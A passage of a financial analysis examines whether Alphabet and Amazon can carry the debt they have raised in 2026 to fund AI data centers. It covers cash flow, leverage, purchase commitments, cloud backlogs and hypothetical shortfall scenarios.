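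The Bank of England is less sure that government bonds would benefit. Funds that have borrowed to buy AI shares may need cash quickly after a large loss, and Treasuries are among the easiest assets to sell. Those sales could make yields jump just as companies and households needed cheaper credit. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much investors have borrowed when the losses begin.

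## Whether Alphabet and Amazon can carry the debt

Alphabet and Amazon can easily pay the interest on what they have borrowed so far. Each $25 billion sale costs the company between $1.3 billion and $1.4 billion a year, or about 0.8% of the cash its operations bring in. Future borrowing may be harder to carry because both companies' spending is growing faster than their cash flow, and Alphabet has signed contracts that would make it hard to cut spending quickly.

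### Cash earned and cash spent

In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet brought in $127 billion from its operations and spent $132 billion on property and equipment, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). The second-quarter figures below come from a Japanese investment blog, Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026). Subtracting them from the half-year totals in Alphabet's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) gives the first-quarter figures.

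| Alphabet in 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | +$10.1 billion |
| Second quarter | $39.1 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Third quarter | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Alphabet still expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the fourth quarter. If its operations bring in about as much as in the third quarter, it will fall $21 billion to $31 billion short that quarter.

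Some of the third-quarter weakness was temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European antitrust fine, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), and spent $3.2 billion on inventory, probably mostly AI chip systems that it will sell to customers. Without those two payments, its free cash flow would have been only slightly negative, even though its capital expenditure was the highest in its history.

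Amazon has a larger gap. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the 12 months to September, 29% more than a year earlier. But its capital expenditure rose by 82% to $210.7 billion, so free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, compared with minus $7.6 billion for the 12 months to June (Amazon, 2026).

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, still expects the company to spend $220 billion in 2026, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Wallstreetcn reported that Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter, which brings the nine-month total to about $172 billion and leaves about $48 billion for the fourth. To meet the forecast, quarterly spending would have to fall by more than a third. That may be possible, because some of the third-quarter money probably paid for equipment that had arrived earlier. Amazon's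 unpaid bills for property and equipment had grown by $20.6 billion in the first half of the year.

Free cash flow excludes spending on acquisitions and stakes in other companies. Amazon spent $39.8 billion on these in the first half of 2026, on top of negative free cash flow of $24.9 billion. The total, $64.7 billion, was close to the $67 billion it raised in long-term debt over the same period.

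Alphabet's free cash flow was still positive in that half-year, at $4.3 billion. The company nevertheless raised $56 billion of debt, spent $34 billion on acquisitions (mainly the security company Wiz) and invested $22 billion in private companies. Until the summer, then, Alphabet could have paid for its data centers with cash from its operations, and its borrowing paid for other purchases and larger reserves.

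Both companies have raised their spending forecasts. Amazon forecast about $200 billion in February and raised the figure by 10% in July. Alphabet's forecast went from a maximum of $185 billion to $205 billion over the same months, and its shares fell after the July increase, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). Amazon expects its spending to rise significantly in 2027. 凤凰网's *Alphabet财报* (2026) puts Alphabet's 2027 spending at more than $300 billion, but it is unclear whether this is the company's own forecast.

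How soon the borrowing stops depends on how fast cash flow grows relative to spending. If Amazon's operating cash flow keeps growing by 29% a year and its capital expenditure by 20%, the gap between them will shrink from $42 billion to about $3 billion in three years. That would fit Invesco's forecast that the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow will turn positive by 2029. If spending instead grows by 40% in 2027, the gap that year will be about $78 billion.

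### What the companies owe and own

At the end of June, Alphabet owed $101 billion and Amazon $129 billion. The debt figures in the next table add bonds sold since then, including Amazon's convertibles, but exclude any money Amazon has drawn from its bank loans. The earnings figures are the latest quarterly figures multiplied by four.

| | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Debt in early December, estimated | $143 billion | $173 billion |
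| Cash and marketable securities, 30 June | $242 billion | $123 billion |
| Yearly interest, estimated | $9 billion | $7 billion |
| Yearly operating income | $162 billion | $112 billion |
| Debt as a multiple of yearly earnings | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The same with lease liabilities added | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| S&P rating | AA+ | AA |

The multiple in the table, a common measure of leverage, is debt divided by earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. A multiple below one means that a company earns more in a year than it owes. Amazon's multiple rises more than Alphabet's when leases count as debt, because Amazon rents a lot of property and had $94 billion of long-term lease liabilities in June.

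Operating income covers interest about 18 times at Alphabet and 16 times at Amazon. The interest figure for Alphabet may overstate the interest on its debt. Its interest in the second quarter came to $1.64 billion, including $363 million that it added to the cost of unfinished buildings and equipment, but the coupons on its notes account for only about $1 billion. The rest may include interest on court judgments. Both companies also earned about as much interest on their savings that quarter as they reported in interest expense.

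S&P rates Alphabet AA+, its second-highest grade, and Amazon AA, its third-highest, so Alphabet would have to fall nine steps to reach junk and Amazon eight. Oracle owes less than either company but is only one step above junk, because its earnings are much smaller. Rating agencies also consider the direction of a company's finances, though, and Alphabet's long-term debt in September was almost six times what it had been a year earlier.

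Alphabet's reserves exceed its debt, but a large part of them isn't cash. Its marketable securities grew by $90 billion in the first half of 2026, although it bought only about $10 billion more of them than it sold. The other $80 billion must have come mostly from rising share prices and from stakes in private companies that had gone public. Those shares could lose much of their value in a bad market for technology companies. The remaining reserves, about $160 billion, only slightly exceed the debt.

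Alphabet's shareholders have provided further protection by buying about $62 billion of new shares. In June the company raised $30.5 billion from ordinary shares (a third of it from Berkshire Hathaway) and $19 billion from preferred shares, for a total of $49.5 billion. Accounts that put the June sale at nearly $85 billion apparently include a program to sell up to $40 billion of shares gradually, but Alphabet had sold none of those by the end of the month. It then sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter.

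The preferred shares pay 6.25% a year until May 2029, when they turn into ordinary shares. Alphabet therefore pays about $1.2 billion a year on them, as it would on a bond, but it never has to repay the $19 billion. It may also pay the dividends in shares if cash is short.

### Customers with signed contracts

Both companies point to contracts their customers have already signed. At the end of September, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a backlog of $578 billion in contracts for future services, Wallstreetcn reported, and Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion. Amazon's backlog equals about three years of AWS revenue at the third quarter's pace, and Alphabet's equals more than four years of Google Cloud revenue. If the two cloud businesses keep their current profit margins, the contracts will bring each company more than $200 billion in operating profit, more than either owes.

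Long-term contracts bring in money only if the customers can pay. Amazon named OpenAI and the AI developer Anthropic among those that had made long-term commitments to its chips, and both have relied on investors to help pay for their growth. If investors stopped providing money, such a customer could fail to pay for computing power it had ordered years in advance. Amazon would still own the servers and could rent them to others, but probably at lower prices, because many data center owners would be looking for customers at the same time.

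Amazon is also one of those investors. Suppose it puts $10 billion into an AI developer, which spends the money on AWS. The revenue counts toward Amazon's operating cash flow, but the investment isn't subtracted from free cash flow, so both figures improve even though no outsider has paid Amazon anything. Amazon hasn't published how much of the AWS backlog depends on its own money, but the amount could be large, because it has agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

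Alphabet has similar ties. Its backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, Rijo reported. Alphabet has also promised up to $20 billion of capital to one private company by 2030 if that company meets certain targets.

Such stakes make reported profits a poor guide for lenders. Alphabet's net income was $112 billion in the second quarter, but that included a pre-tax gain of $99 billion on shares it owned. Amazon recorded $53 billion of other income, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. A crisis among AI developers would reduce cloud revenue and the value of these holdings at the same time, so lenders can't count on the shares to make up for lost sales.

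### How much spending the companies can cut

The usual answer to worries about the hyperscalers' debt is that the companies can stop building. Alphabet's operations generated about $180 billion in cash in the 12 months to September. If it halved its current capital budget, it would have about $80 billion a year left over and could repay all its bonds in under two years.

Alphabet's contracts make that far harder. By the end of September it had committed to $924.4 billion of purchases, up from $707 billion in June. Most of the June total was for long-term supply of chips and other equipment, under contracts Alphabet expects to complete by 2030. If it spread the whole $924.4 billion evenly through 2030, it would pay about $217 billion a year, more than its entire capital expenditure in 2026.

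That average somewhat overstates the pressure. The total includes electricity that Alphabet will buy until 2054, video rights, and components for systems that it will sell to customers. Suppliers may also agree to deliver later, especially if they want Alphabet's business in the next decade. But some of the energy contracts require Alphabet to pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less, so a sudden halt would save much less than the full budget.

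The debt total excludes two further Alphabet obligations. The company had signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that hadn't yet begun. It had also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Under some of these, Alphabet pays if a building's tenant doesn't. The guarantees cost little while AI companies prosper, but would come due when many of those companies were failing.

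A bond investor who looks only at Alphabet's $143 billion of debt will miss most of its purchase commitments. Alphabet will receive chips and electricity in return, so these commitments don't make it insolvent. But they reduce its freedom to respond to bad news, and that freedom is one of the main reasons lenders regard it as safe.

### Forty-year notes and six-year servers

The longest notes from both summer sales mature in 2066, but the companies depreciate servers over about six years, so Alphabet may still be paying interest on this year's notes after replacing the servers six times.

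About 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, by cost, is servers and network equipment, and the rest is mostly land and buildings, which last longer. Amazon says its data centers last more than 30 years. If servers and network equipment last six years and everything else lasts 30, the average asset in Alphabet's mix lasts 15.6 years. Alphabet's August notes have an average maturity of 15.5 years and Amazon's July notes 14.6, so each sale as a whole roughly matches the life of the assets. If servers make up three quarters of new spending, as they well might during a rush for AI chips, the average asset lasts only 12 years and the notes are somewhat too long.

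Long-term debt on short-lived equipment is harmless if the equipment earns enough. In a hypothetical case, a company sells $1 billion of 40-year notes at 6.5% and spends the money on servers it must replace every six years. It saves what the servers earn after running costs and interest. If the savings don't cover the next set of servers, it borrows the difference at the same rate.

| | Servers earn $232 million a year | Servers earn $150 million a year |
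|---|---|---|
| First year's interest | $65 million | $65 million |
| Savings after six years | $1 billion | $510 million |
| Debt after the first replacement | $1 billion | $1.49 billion |
| Debt after the second | $1 billion | $2.17 billion |
| Debt after the third | $1 billion | $3.12 billion |

With the higher earnings, the company can replace its servers indefinitely without new debt, so it never has to find a lender when credit is tight. With the lower earnings, it ends up with three times the debt and no more computing power. Shorter notes would have left the servers no more profitable, but would have forced the company back to its lenders after six years, when it had saved only half of what it owed. The lenders could then have refused. Long notes let a weak investment continue for longer, at the noteholders' expense.

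Financing a long-lived asset with short-term debt is usually more dangerous than the reverse. A developer that builds a 30-year data center with a three-year loan can go bankrupt, even if the building is full, when nobody will refinance the loan in the third year. Alphabet and Amazon avoid that risk for four decades by selling 40-year notes.

So the outcome depends mainly on what the servers earn. Amazon says they break even in under three years. In the example, servers that break even in three years and last six bring in $2 billion in total. That covers the interest and the next set of servers, and leaves about $600 million.

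Amazon's accounts allow a rough check of its claim. In the second quarter, AWS's operating income rose $6.5 billion from a year earlier, and depreciation across the company rose $4.8 billion. At an annual rate, that is about $45 billion in additional earnings before depreciation. Amazon's capital expenditure, which includes buildings and warehouses, was $103 billion in the year to June 2025 and $169 billion in the following year. Depending on which year's spending produced the extra earnings, the investment pays for itself in 2.3 to 3.8 years. The claim about servers is therefore plausible, although some of the growth must have come from older equipment and from services unrelated to AI.

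These earnings reflect a shortage of computing power. Jassy told investors that customers take new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it. Prices could fall once supply catches up. A server bought in 2026 may also earn less in its fifth year than in its first, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

Depreciation will also reduce profits for years. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of it in the third quarter, far less than its $51.4 billion of capital expenditure, partly because it doesn't start depreciating equipment until the equipment is in use. In June it had $123 billion of assets that weren't yet in service. At the same proportions and useful lives as above, every $200 billion of spending adds about $23 billion to Alphabet's yearly depreciation. This takes no cash out of the company, but Alphabet needs that much more revenue to keep its profit from falling.

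### If AI revenue falls short

Alphabet's other businesses would protect its lenders if AI earned less than expected. Google Services, which includes search and YouTube, earned $39.2 billion of operating income in the third quarter. At that rate, it could cover the company's interest 17 times over even if Google Cloud earned nothing. Amazon depends more on the cloud, which produced 63% of its operating income, but its retail businesses alone earned enough to cover its interest about six times.

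The table shows where the strain would appear for a hypothetical company much like Alphabet. The company has $140 billion of debt and $160 billion of cash, and it plans to spend $250 billion a year for four years. It expects its operations to bring in an average of $240 billion a year, but AI revenue falls short and they bring in only $150 billion. That is $30 billion below Alphabet's current level, a drop equal to about two thirds of Google Cloud's yearly operating income. The table excludes interest on new debt.

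| | As planned | Shortfall, full spending | Shortfall, spending cut to $200 billion | Shortfall, spending cut to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash gap or surplus each year | −$10 billion | −$100 billion | −$50 billion | +$50 billion |
| Cash left after four years | $120 billion | none | none | $360 billion |
| Debt after four years | $140 billion | $380 billion | $180 billion | $140 billion |

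Even in the worst case, the company can pay its interest. At 6.5%, another $240 billion of debt costs $15.6 billion a year, about a tenth of its reduced cash flow. But its cash is gone and its debt has nearly tripled, so its credit rating would probably have fallen several notches long before the fourth year. The third case is the most relevant to Alphabet, whose supply contracts may keep its spending near $200 billion. In that case, debt rises by only $40 billion, but the company uses up the reserves that made it look safe.

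Shareholders would suffer before bondholders. Alphabet bought back $28 billion of shares in the first half of 2025 but none in the first nine months of 2026, even though its business was still growing quickly. In a real shortfall, it would probably next cut its building plans as far as its contracts allowed and sell more shares at a lower price. It would miss an interest payment only as a last resort, if at all.

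Holders of the summer notes could still lose a good deal of money without a default. In November, Meta paid a spread over Treasuries about one percentage point higher than Alphabet's in August, though its credit rating was only two steps lower. If investors demanded that extra point from Alphabet, its 40-year notes would lose about 13% of their price, equal to about two years of interest.
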